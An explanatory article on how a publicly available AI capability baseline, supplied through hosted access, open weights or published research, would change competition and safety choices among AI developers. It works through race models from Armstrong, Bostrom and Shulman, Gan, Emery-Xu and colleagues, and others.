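# Competition for private AI capability above a publicly available baseline

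## What a public AI baseline is and why it might change a race

A public AI baseline is the level of AI capability that everyone can use at a given time. Some developers have more capable systems, and others want them. Since about 2015, technology executives, philosophers and policy writers have argued for keeping the baseline high, so that anyone could consult a very capable AI advisor on the same terms as everyone else. Most of them want this as a check on concentrated power. The baseline also matters to the race between the firms and states that develop AI, but the direction of its effect is disputed. Rivals might have less to race for if everyone had a good advisor, or they might race for whatever capability the public lacks.

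The concern about power arises even with an AI that only answers questions. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls such an AI an oracle and notes that people might misuse one even if it works exactly as intended. An oracle can still be powerful, because its owner can ask for a blueprint and then carry it out. If only one company had an oracle better than any human expert, that company could ask how to design the next chip, where the flaws in a rival's software lie, or which argument would persuade a legislature, while everyone else relied on human advice. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) treats access to an oracle as a powerful resource, a concern separate from whether the oracle itself behaves well. It cites a present-day design of this kind, the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and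 colleagues, which combines a model of the world with a component that answers questions about it.

Who would have access is an open question. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe possibilities ranging from only the leaders of the AI companies to everyone with a copy of the software. They argue that if only a small group can get superintelligent advice, it may become hard to hold that group to account. The obvious remedy is universal access, which Elon Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI, because if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have an "AI superpower". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still argues this way in *Our principles* (2026), where he describes a choice between a handful of companies controlling superintelligence and people holding it in a decentralized way. Mark Zuckerberg makes a similar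 case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt replied to Zuckerberg in the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* that a company that distributes powerful AI to individuals may expand what they can do while also strengthening its own market position and its control over the technology. Their objection is a good one, partly because of what the company keeps for itself.

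A *public advisor* is an AI system that answers questions and that anyone may use on equal terms. The *public baseline* is the capability available to everyone, through such an advisor or by other means. The *private margin* is the capability a firm or state holds above that baseline. OpenAI's plans are an example. *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025) called for "a strong baseline for everyone" but added that this did not mean unmediated access to the most advanced systems. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) listed among the company's goals a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence) for everyone on Earth and an automated AI researcher to speed up the company's own work. If the automated researcher turns out stronger than the personal AGI, the difference is OpenAI's private margin.

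The margin differs from the *lead*, which is the distance between the first competitor and the second. If the public baseline is at 100 on some scale, the second firm at 110 and the first at 115, the first firm's margin is 15 and its lead is 5. If the baseline rises to 108 and the firms stay where they are, the margin falls to 7 but the lead is still 5.

### Three ways to supply a baseline

Under *hosted access* a company runs the model on its own computers, and users send questions and receive answers. The company can refuse a question, ration use or change the price. Axios (2026), in *Zuckerberg*, reported that Meta's plan combines free or affordable access for all with a "dynamic auction mechanism" through which paying users get extra computing power, so some people could use the advisor much more than others. A rival can use the advisor for its own AI research, or it can train a model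 on the advisor's answers until that model acquires some of the same abilities, which is called *distillation*. The host can try to block both. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic has begun trying to stop people from using its models for frontier AI research.

A model has *open weights* if its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. A rival can then modify the model, train it further and use it without the developer's knowledge. The developer cannot take the model back, so a baseline of open weights can rise but hardly fall. However, the rival cannot tell from the parameters how the developer made them or how it will make better ones.

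*Immediate publication of research findings* gives rivals the method to build the next model themselves, so they differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, uses "openness" to mean releasing all relevant source code as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and insights. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies the limiting case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once and all labs work from one shared frontier, the highest capability anyone has reached. Gan calls this "open source", a much stronger condition than open weights, and lists how real releases differ from it: they come with a lag, labs keep some research private, and the findings also reach foreign rivals.

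A person with a phone and no data center benefits greatly from hosted access and almost not at all from a published algorithm. A competing lab usually benefits much more from the algorithm. A policy can therefore greatly raise the public baseline while giving rivals little to build on, or greatly help rivals without giving the public an advisor. People who argue about "access" often conflate these two effects.

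Even a generous public AI advisor would probably withhold some information. MacAskill and Moorhouse want wide access to superintelligent advice but would exclude some dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons. That restriction gives a private advantage to anyone exempt from it, even if access is otherwise equal.

### Three predictions

The hopeful prediction is that a public baseline would make racing less intense, because no one could win a monopoly on superhuman advice. Bostrom argues that developers who expect a full share of AI's benefits whether or not they win have less reason to put speed before safety. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that rivals have reason to agree early on how to split power and resources after superintelligence, because before anyone knows who will win, a guaranteed 20 percent is worth more than a 20 percent chance of everything.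 A public advisor would be a partial guarantee of this kind, covering advice but not the chips, factories or weapons that turn advice into power.

*On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* proposes a way to protect the guarantee against a winner who stops sharing. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Developers would give everyone each new model before building the next, and would keep every step small enough that the new model could not defeat all the earlier ones combined. A developer that kept a model for itself would then risk a conflict it could not win. The essay puts the chance of this working at perhaps 1 to 10 percent, and says it would need a binding international agreement anyway.

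A second prediction is that the race shifts to private capability above the baseline. If every firm and every army has the same advisor, it gives none of them an edge, so they need something better to get one. In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and each lab's odds depend only on the differences between arrival dates. If every lab arrived a month earlier, nobody's odds would change. A baseline that lifts all competitors equally also leaves the odds in such a contest unchanged, so the competitors have as much reason to hurry as before, even though the public is better off.

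The third and most pessimistic prediction is that a baseline intensifies racing because more competitors start near the front. Bostrom imagines that making an otherwise finished AI safe takes six more months of work. A developer with an eight-month lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead would have to give up first place. Openness shortens leads. It also adds competitors, which makes it more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without the safeguards. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes the same danger from hosted access, since rivals can use a public model to automate their research or can distill the model itself. It says this may be the biggest downside of public release but still tentatively favors release, partly because release spreads power.

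Bostrom illustrates how openness lets new competitors in with a calculation he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose an AI requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* per year. Within *y* years, a lone researcher has a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a group of *n* researchers has it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*). The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the individual to have all the ideas. With *ry* = 0.1 and a group of ten, the group is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed if five ideas are missing, but less than 7 times as likely if four of the five are already public. Publication can therefore turn outsiders with almost no chance of finishing first into *serious competitors*, meaning ones with a real chance of doing so.

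These predictions can all be partly true. For example, a hosted advisor might remove one prize, leave another in place and speed up the competitors behind the frontier.

### What decides between them

How hard competitors race depends mostly on a few quantities. The *prize* is what a competitor gains by finishing first, which might be a few years of high profits or, at the extreme, a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. A public baseline reduces racing only to the extent that it shrinks the prize. The *lead* determines whether the front-runner can slow down and still finish first. Zuckerberg thinks leads can be a matter of weeks, and Axios reported that he wrote in his manifesto that holding back American models by even a month could put American leadership at risk. The *number of serious competitors* matters because restraint usually works only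 if all of them hold back.

The *hazard* is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Gan notes that a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. In the models of AI races, the hazard is shared, so a disaster at one lab ruins the others too, and even selfish firms have some reason to be careful. But a higher hazard does not always make firms more careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop, and danger begins once the frontier passes the level that safety work has made safe. When the firms are tied, they both pause if they are only a little above the safe level and race if they are far above it. A baseline that carried every lab well past the safe level could therefore remove their incentive to pause.

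Race models combine the four quantities by calculating a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of choices, one for each competitor, such that no competitor would gain by changing only its own. This equilibrium is not necessarily the outcome that the competitors like best.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a case that makes a convenient example. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm in that model prefers to stop if, and only if, its rivals stop. With two firms and made-up payoffs, one firm's position might look like this, and its rival's is the mirror image:

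| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stops** | 3 | 0 |
| **Firm continues** | 2 | 1 |

Stopping together is an equilibrium, because a firm that continued alone would get 2 instead of 3. Continuing together is also an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped alone would get 0 instead of 1. If a firm that continues alone gets 4 instead of 2, continuing is better whatever the rival does, and both firms end up with 1 although both would prefer 3.

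If the payoff of 4 came from a monopoly on good advice, a public advisor could lower it to 2 and make joint restraint possible again, which is the damping prediction. If it came from being ahead, the payoff stays at 4 and firms keep racing for capability above the public baseline. The number of rivals matters even when the payoff is only 2. With the payoffs in the table, a firm does better to stop only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to stop. It therefore stops if it has one rival who stops with probability 0.9. If it has nine such rivals, who decide independently and any one of whom can spoil the restraint, the chance that all of them stop is only 39 percent, so the firm continues.

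### Evidence about an advisor that does not yet exist

Nobody has yet run a public advisor that is both superhuman and open to all on equal terms, so all the evidence is indirect. Formal models can show which of the four quantities would reverse a prediction and at what point, but not what their actual values are. Gan describes the calibrated model's inputs as a scenario rather than estimates, and runs the model with both a 75 percent and a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

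Militaries and traders have both valued an advantage over a public baseline. The United States once gave civilians a coarser satellite-positioning signal than its own forces used, and stock exchanges publish prices that some traders pay heavily to see a moment sooner. Neither case carried a shared risk of catastrophe, so they are much more relevant to the prize and the lead than to the hazard.

Measurements of current models can show how large private margins are and how quickly laggards close them. They are the most direct evidence on AI, but strong public models already exist, so there is no current race without them to compare against. Laboratory experiments allow that kind of comparison by guaranteeing a minimum to some groups of players but not others, then measuring how hard each group competes. However, the players are volunteers competing for modest sums, with far less to gain or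 lose than a frontier lab.

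## How a public baseline changes safety choices in a race model

A competitor that is ahead can use some of its lead to improve safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, and several later models extend it. A public baseline could change both how far ahead the leader is and how much a team loses by coming second. In the model, a shorter lead makes the winner less safe, but a smaller loss from coming second makes it safer.

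In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. The team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Complete safety therefore lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability would. If μ is well below 1, skipping precautions affects who wins more than capability does.

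A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity can exist without hostility. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two sources of enmity. The competitors may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that coming second is very harmful. A public advisor could plausibly reduce the harm of coming second.

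### Why the leader's safety depends on its lead

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can match its score only by choosing *s* − Δ. Winning at that level would be worth *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team is indifferent when

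*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if Δ is at least *e*. A level higher than Δ/*e* would let the second team gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking, while a lower level would add risk without any benefit to the leader.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader chooses safety of 0.4 and there is a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just below 0.2, but that would be worth about 0.2 to it, and staying behind is worth the same (half of 0.4). The leader wins, and the second team affects the outcome only through the threat to overtake.

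### Adding a baseline

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a public baseline, but their model can accommodate one with a single change, a minimum capability *f* for every team. A team below *f* rises to *f*, and a team above it keeps its own capability. Published methods or open weights would work this way if each team could use either the public system or its own, whichever was better.

The expected lead is then easy to calculate. A capability level *x* above *f* lies between the two teams if one of them is below *x* and the other above it, which has probability 2(*x*/μ)(1 − *x*/μ). Adding this up from *f* to μ gives an expected lead of

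μ(1/3 − φ² + 2φ³/3), where φ = *f*/μ.

With μ = 1 and no baseline, the expected lead is 1/3. A baseline of 0.5 halves it to 1/6. Averaging the leader's safety over all possible leads gives these chances of disaster:

| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **No baseline** | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| **Baseline of 0.5** | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The baseline alone raises the risk from 0.67 to 0.83. If it also halves enmity, meaning how bad losing is for a team, the risk returns to 0.67. A baseline that halves the lead therefore makes the race safer only if it cuts enmity by more than half.

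Most of the harm from a public baseline comes from ties. With a baseline of 0.5, there is a one in four chance that both teams would otherwise have been below it and now start level. Tied teams have no lead to give up for safety, so they choose zero safety whenever enmity is above zero. Unless enmity is zero, the overall risk therefore cannot fall below φ², where φ is the baseline, however small the prize becomes. With a baseline of 0.75, enmity would have to fall from 1 to about 0.11 to keep the risk at 0.67.

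A baseline that stays below the second competitor does not change the lead. In the model, the baseline raises risk because it sometimes lifts the runner-up. This happens less often when there are many teams, since the best two are then usually above the baseline. With five teams and enmity of 1, the risk is 0.83 without a baseline and 0.85 with a baseline of 0.5. A baseline that brought three new teams into a two-team race would raise the risk much more, from 0.67 to 0.85. In a race that currently has two or three serious competitors, new entrants may matter more than any help the baseline gives the existing runner-up.

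### Bostrom's two arguments about openness

Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 model, later argued on both sides of this trade-off. Openness makes the race closer, which can leave the leader without time to pause for safety work and rules out any safety measure that makes the AI perform worse. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a leader with a large lead could use the slow one for a while and try to organize an agreement against launching the fast one, but a leader with no lead to spare would be overtaken.

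In favor of openness, he argues that a close race makes it less likely that one developer monopolizes the benefits. Developers might also commit to sharing, for instance through promises of openness that are hard to withdraw, which would weaken the motive to rush. In the formula, the argument against openness is about Δ and the argument for sharing is about *e*. A developer that wants to lower *e* without lowering Δ should therefore share its AI's output, through hosted access, before it shares the method.

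Bostrom thinks the closer race is, on balance, bad if the aim is to minimize existential risk. He thinks even the wider spread of power has drawbacks as well as benefits, because a world with many independent powers may be unable to stop one of them from releasing something catastrophic. He finds a close race easier to defend from the standpoint of people alive today.

### When a small lead does not decide the race

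In the 2013 model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore make winning a matter of probability. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The parameter *m*, called decisiveness in the model, measures *contest sensitivity*, meaning how strongly a head start raises the chance of winning. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 62 percent of the time if *m* = 5 and 88 percent if *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

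Lower contest sensitivity makes a baseline much less dangerous. In this version, two equally capable competitors each choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. With *m* = 5 and enmity of 1, each chooses 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent rather than 100 percent. Halving enmity raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20 percent. In the 2013 model, the same reduction in enmity would not have made equally capable teams any safer. Whether a smaller prize can make up for a shorter lead therefore depends heavily on how much luck affects the race.

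Emery-Xu and colleagues also revise a result from Armstrong and colleagues about information. Armstrong and colleagues had found that a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They had also found that when enmity is high, it is usually more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. This is because teams that know everyone's capability take the most risk when they are close in capability, whereas teams that know only their own take the most risk when they are weak. A weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which is less likely than two teams being close.

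When the model includes luck, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. For μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, it is riskier only if *m* is above about 6. Below that, states that can see a large gap compete less, and even close rivals become much more careful because skimping on safety gains them little.

The paper's historical cases fit this account, though the authors chose them as illustrations and could not measure *m* in any of them. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information might have prevented some of this buildup. By contrast, after the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States could see that it was a close second and sped up its own program.

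A public AI model gives competitors partial information. Each knows that its rivals can do at least as much as the public model, but not how large their private margins are. Whether revealing those margins would make the race safer depends on *m*, which Emery-Xu and colleagues expect to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Many new AI models are iterations of earlier ones, so revealing margins may not always make the race safer.

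### How sharing the prize lowers enmity

A public advisor would change enmity by changing what winners and losers get. Suppose a firm values winning at 10, losing to a rival at 2 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. If the advisor raises the value of losing to 6, enmity falls to 0.4. If the advisor instead adds 4 to the values of both winning and losing, enmity falls only to (14 − 6)/14 = 0.57.

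Even a benefit that everyone shares equally makes firms somewhat more careful, because a disaster would destroy it. But the effect is weak, since a shared advisor would halve enmity only if it were worth as much to the firm as winning the race. An advisor that reduces the winner's advantage is more effective.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, work out a more direct way to share. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give away a share τ of any extremely large profits from AI. The firms may like the good causes that receive the money less than they like keeping it. The model measures this dislike with a number *d* (*donation enmity*), which is 0 if a firm values the donation as much as its own profit and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies enmity by

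(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*),

and the leader's safety rises accordingly.

To offset the baseline of 0.5 above, firms would have to halve enmity by pledging 50 percent of the windfall if *d* = 0, about 63 percent if *d* = 0.4 and 83 percent if *d* = 0.8. These pledges are very large, but selfish firms may still want to make them. In the paper's main example, with two firms, μ = 2 and enmity of 0.5, firms that do not yet know who is ahead gain from pledging everything as long as *d* is at most about 0.4. They give up profit but are much more likely to survive to earn any, and they gain more when the race is more dangerous.

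A firm that already knows it is ahead may also want to join. If it would otherwise choose safety of 0.4, and *d* is 0.25, a pledge of two-thirds of the windfall is enough to bring it to complete safety, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.83. If the two firms are level, however, only a pledge of the entire windfall works, so a baseline that produces ties would require full sharing.

The clause's weak point is enforcement. Bova and colleagues solve the problem of getting firms to join by having the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, but they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The winner's promise is not needed for an advisor that is already public, but it is needed for the winner's next system, which may be most of the prize.

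### What happens when the assumptions change

The 2013 model has a single finish line. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race in which two states learn over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the risk is lower while the laggard stays behind, as in the 2013 model. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the risk falls when it catches up, because a state that is slightly too far behind to win safely has a strong reason to gamble on deploying early, and may push the leader to do the same.

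Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a related result in a model where a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their formulas imply that in a winner-takes-all race where capability matters much more than luck, if one state leads by 0.2, a joint pause is stable only if the harm from a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times the value of winning. Below that, the laggard would race. If the states are level, a joint pause can be stable once the harm is at least 1.6 times the value of winning. But a joint race is also stable until the harm reaches 8.9 times that value, so each state has to trust the other to pause.

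These results differ from those of the 2013 model because the laggard can win. In the 2013 model, the leader always cuts its safety just enough to keep the laggard from trying. Once luck matters, or the leader can no longer adjust its safety so finely, a desperate laggard is also a danger, and a baseline that helps it catch up could reduce the risk. A smaller prize helps in either case. Halving the winner's advantage in the model of Roussel and colleagues lowers the two thresholds for level states from 1.6 to 0.3 and from 8.9 to 3.9.

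Capabilities are also fixed in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep this assumption, arguing that such races are usually too short for a state to increase its military budget much. Their argument is more convincing for a final sprint than for a competition lasting years, in which a baseline could change how much everyone invests. Gan and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead let competitors choose their speed. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Beyond a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources toward speed, which is another reason to worry about a baseline that creates new competitors.

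A public advisor that was good at safety research could also reduce how much of its lead a team gives up to take precautions. If it halved that amount, the leader could have twice as much safety with the same lead. In the two-team example, this would offset the baseline of 0.5 without any change in enmity. However, Stafford and colleagues argue that when a technology becomes safer, states may respond by deploying more dangerous versions of it, which sometimes raises the total risk.

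Finally, the 2013 model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This makes a public baseline look safer than it is, because a baseline puts capable systems in the hands of the losers as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption by letting overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions. The risk rises because losers tend to be less careful and because each state bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. When enmity is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, making the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, instead of not at all, can halve the safety that each state chooses. Bostrom adds that systems built from the same public code might all share the same flaw, in which case having many of them would offer little protection.

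## How a public baseline changes the speed of a race

Unlike in the final sprint of the 2013 model, competitors in a race that lasts years choose how fast to go, and a public baseline could change that choice. Gan's model is a good place to start because it measures both the reasons to hurry and the reason to wait in percent per month.

### What a month is worth to a lab

Gan models several labs through a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and a share *x* into capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that slows down has more computing power when it reaches each later stage. Halving *x* from 50 to 25 percent therefore delays the end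 of the period only from 18 months to about 22.

Using a strong model adds hazard every month, and training a stronger one adds hazard with every gain in capability. The knowledge gained from a year of safety research cuts both hazards at every later stage to 36 percent of what they would otherwise be. A lab that delays has more safety knowledge when it reaches the most dangerous models, but it also spends longer using the models it already has. Gan calls the net effect of one more month of delay the *value of a month*, or *V*. It is the reduction in the cumulative hazard *H*, where the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In the main scenario, *V* is higher when labs are going faster.

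If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth *B* and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. A lab that arrives after *T* months wins with a probability proportional to e^(−κ*T*), where κ is the contest sensitivity. With κ at 0.075 a month, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

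Suppose three labs are level in a race for a prize of 3*B*, and one could speed up enough to arrive a month sooner. Its chance of winning would rise from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which adds 2.5 percent to its expected payoff. Receiving the prize a month earlier adds another 0.25 percent. Speeding up also increases the hazard, but only by *V*/3, because only one of the three labs has sped up. The lab keeps accelerating until *V*/3 reaches 2.75 percent, when *V* is about 8.3 percent a month.

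For *N* labs, the stopping point is

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate and π = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to earn. The right-hand side is the *hurdle*, the hazard reduction a lab demands before it accepts another month of delay. Of the 8.3 percent, *Nr* accounts for 0.75 and the contest for 7.5.

The hurdle is much lower under a common rule that sets one research share for all labs. Some lab wins the prize at any speed, so going faster only brings the prize sooner, and the whole hazard counts instead of a third of it. The labs as a group do best where *V* = *r*, or 0.25 percent a month.

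### How fast three labs go

Gan's results for several versions of the race are:

| | Research share (%) | Takeoff (months) | Risk of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs racing** | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| **Two labs racing** | 11 | 28 | 53 |
| **Four or five labs racing** | 95 | 15 | 81 |
| **Three labs, κ halved** | 8 | 29 | 49 |
| **Three labs, κ = 0** | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| **Common rule, at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
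| **Common rule** | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The first row contains inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and chose the κ that produces that split. The 69 months and 6 percent follow from these inputs, which describe a scenario and are not estimates.

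The common rule also maximizes only the labs' joint profit. It leaves out customers' gains from AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the best pace for society could be faster or slower than the rule's.

How much a public baseline could reduce risk by weakening the contest depends partly on how dangerous the takeoff is. In the main scenario, removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead, removing the contest achieves 69 percent of the common rule's reduction. These shares also depend on what is changed first. If each lab first had to count all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39 percent of the improvement in the main scenario and 20 percent in the milder one. The order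 matters because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives every private gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

### Why full publication slows the labs

When every lab publishes its findings immediately, a lab that does more research brings every lab's arrival forward by the same amount. Its chance of winning stays at 1 in *N*, so it has no competitive reason to hurry.

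Publication also changes how much of the danger a lab takes into account. With separate frontiers, a lab gets the full benefit of its own earlier arrival but adds only a fraction of the industry's hazard. With a shared frontier, one lab's extra research moves both everyone's arrival date and the shared hazard by one *N*th as much as the same increase by all *N* labs would. Each lab therefore faces the same trade-off as the whole industry and stops at the same point, *V* = *r*, so labs slow to the coordinated pace without any rule.

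A hosted advisor doesn't do this, because it gives rivals answers but not the findings behind them. Even real publication falls short, for the three reasons Gan gives: delay, private research and foreign rivals.

A lab that publishes late has a head start for as long as the delay lasts, and even a short delay can matter a lot near the end of a takeoff. At full speed, the second half of the capability scale takes about three months, so a lab that published everything three months late could finish the takeoff while its published findings were still at the halfway point.

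A lab's private margin, its capability above the public baseline, comes from research it doesn't share. Every lab starts from the same baseline, but a private finding speeds up only the lab that holds it, which improves that lab's odds of winning. This supports the prediction that competition will shift to capability above the baseline.

Gan's calculation does not include foreign rivals. A foreign lab could read all the published research without publishing any of its own. Domestic labs could not get ahead of it by publishing faster, because it would receive whatever they found. They could gain on it only through private research, which would revive the competition for private capability.

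Another, more technical reason for caution is that Gan defines the speed of the shared frontier by the labs' average research share, so three labs that pool their findings move no faster than one lab working alone at that share. Real labs would probably avoid a lot of duplicated work by pooling, so any given amount of research would take them further, though they would still have reason to slow down.

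Shared technology can also make firms release products too early. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release an AI now or test it first and release later. The first to release gets a larger share of the market. The more alike the two technologies are, the more likely both firms are to release prematurely. Releasing early is profitable when it takes customers from a rival that would otherwise have entered later. A rival with similar technology is more likely to have a safe product whenever the firm does, and so more likely to be such a rival. But if testing is unreliable, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and learn from what happens.

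The labs in Gan's model have no such choice, because they all reach the end of the takeoff together and the prize doesn't depend on who releases first. Publishing findings would end the competition over research, but labs could still compete over release dates, possibly more fiercely.

### A smaller contest with more competitors

A public advisor might weaken the contest without removing it. Customers who already have a good free advisor, for example, might be less willing to commit to the first lab that offers something better. If this halves κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds by 1.6 instead of 2.5, and the hurdle falls from 8.3 to 4.5 percent a month. Risk then falls from 75 to 49 percent, almost as low as under a common rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months.

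A smaller prize could have the same effect, but the prize would have to fall by two-thirds, from 3*B* to *B*, because π measures the prize relative to everything else the labs earn.

If the same advisor lets in new competitors, with κ still halved and Π = 3*B*, the formula gives a hurdle of 5.8 percent a month for four labs, 6.9 percent for five and about 8.5 percent for seven. Four new labs would more than cancel the benefit of halving κ.

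This calculation assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many labs there are, so each lab takes less of it into account as others enter. Gan also considers a fixed amount of hazard per lab. In that case, the hurdle in the example would fall from 4.5 percent with three labs to 3.6 percent with seven, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what each lab can expect. Each lab might then go more slowly, but more than twice as many labs would be creating hazard. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, with κ at its original value, total risk rises with the number of labs under either assumption.

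In the milder scenario, halving the contest lowers the hurdle less, from 1.7 to about 1.2 percent. The contest is a smaller part of the hurdle there, so a public baseline can remove less of the racing.

The advisor could also make everyone's research faster. With κ at its original value, Gan's racing labs choose a research share of 33 percent if a full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, 50 percent if it lasts 18, and 95 percent, the maximum, if it lasts 12. The full-speed risk is 75 percent in each case, so a shorter takeoff spreads it over fewer months. Each month of exposure is then more dangerous, and delay protects a lab less. An advisor that helped all labs equally with AI research could therefore make them race harder.

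Help with safety research has a better effect, though labs' response offsets part of it. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and labs keep their research share at 50 percent, risk falls from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs respond by raising their research share to 61 percent, so risk falls only to 66 percent.

### Fragmentation, resources and a public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous, but in their model this is because crowding makes firms move resources from safety to speed. Gan's labs each bring their own computing power and always spend 5 percent of it on safety.

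Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the paper, explained in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) why firms past the critical market size race even when AGI has negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. A public advisor would do little to change that reasoning unless it made winning less valuable.

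The number of firms also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but past the critical market size it makes AGI more dangerous. A public advisor that does useful research work resembles a grant of resources to every firm, so it may improve safety in an industry of two or three firms and reduce it in a crowded one. If the advisor also brings in new firms, it could push a small industry past the critical size.

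The two models give different results when a single firm shows restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly and safely, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's main scenario, when one of three labs cuts its research share to the coordinated level, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. Risk falls to 57 percent, an improvement about a quarter as large as under a common rule.

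If one lab holds back by a smaller amount, its rivals in Gan's model may even speed up. When the race is nearly level, they slow down only if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2). Three labs with a prize of 3*B* are on the boundary, and four labs would need a prize of more than 8*B*. A public baseline that shrank the prize or added competitors would leave the prize too small to meet this condition. The race might be slower overall, but one lab's restraint would do less to slow the others.

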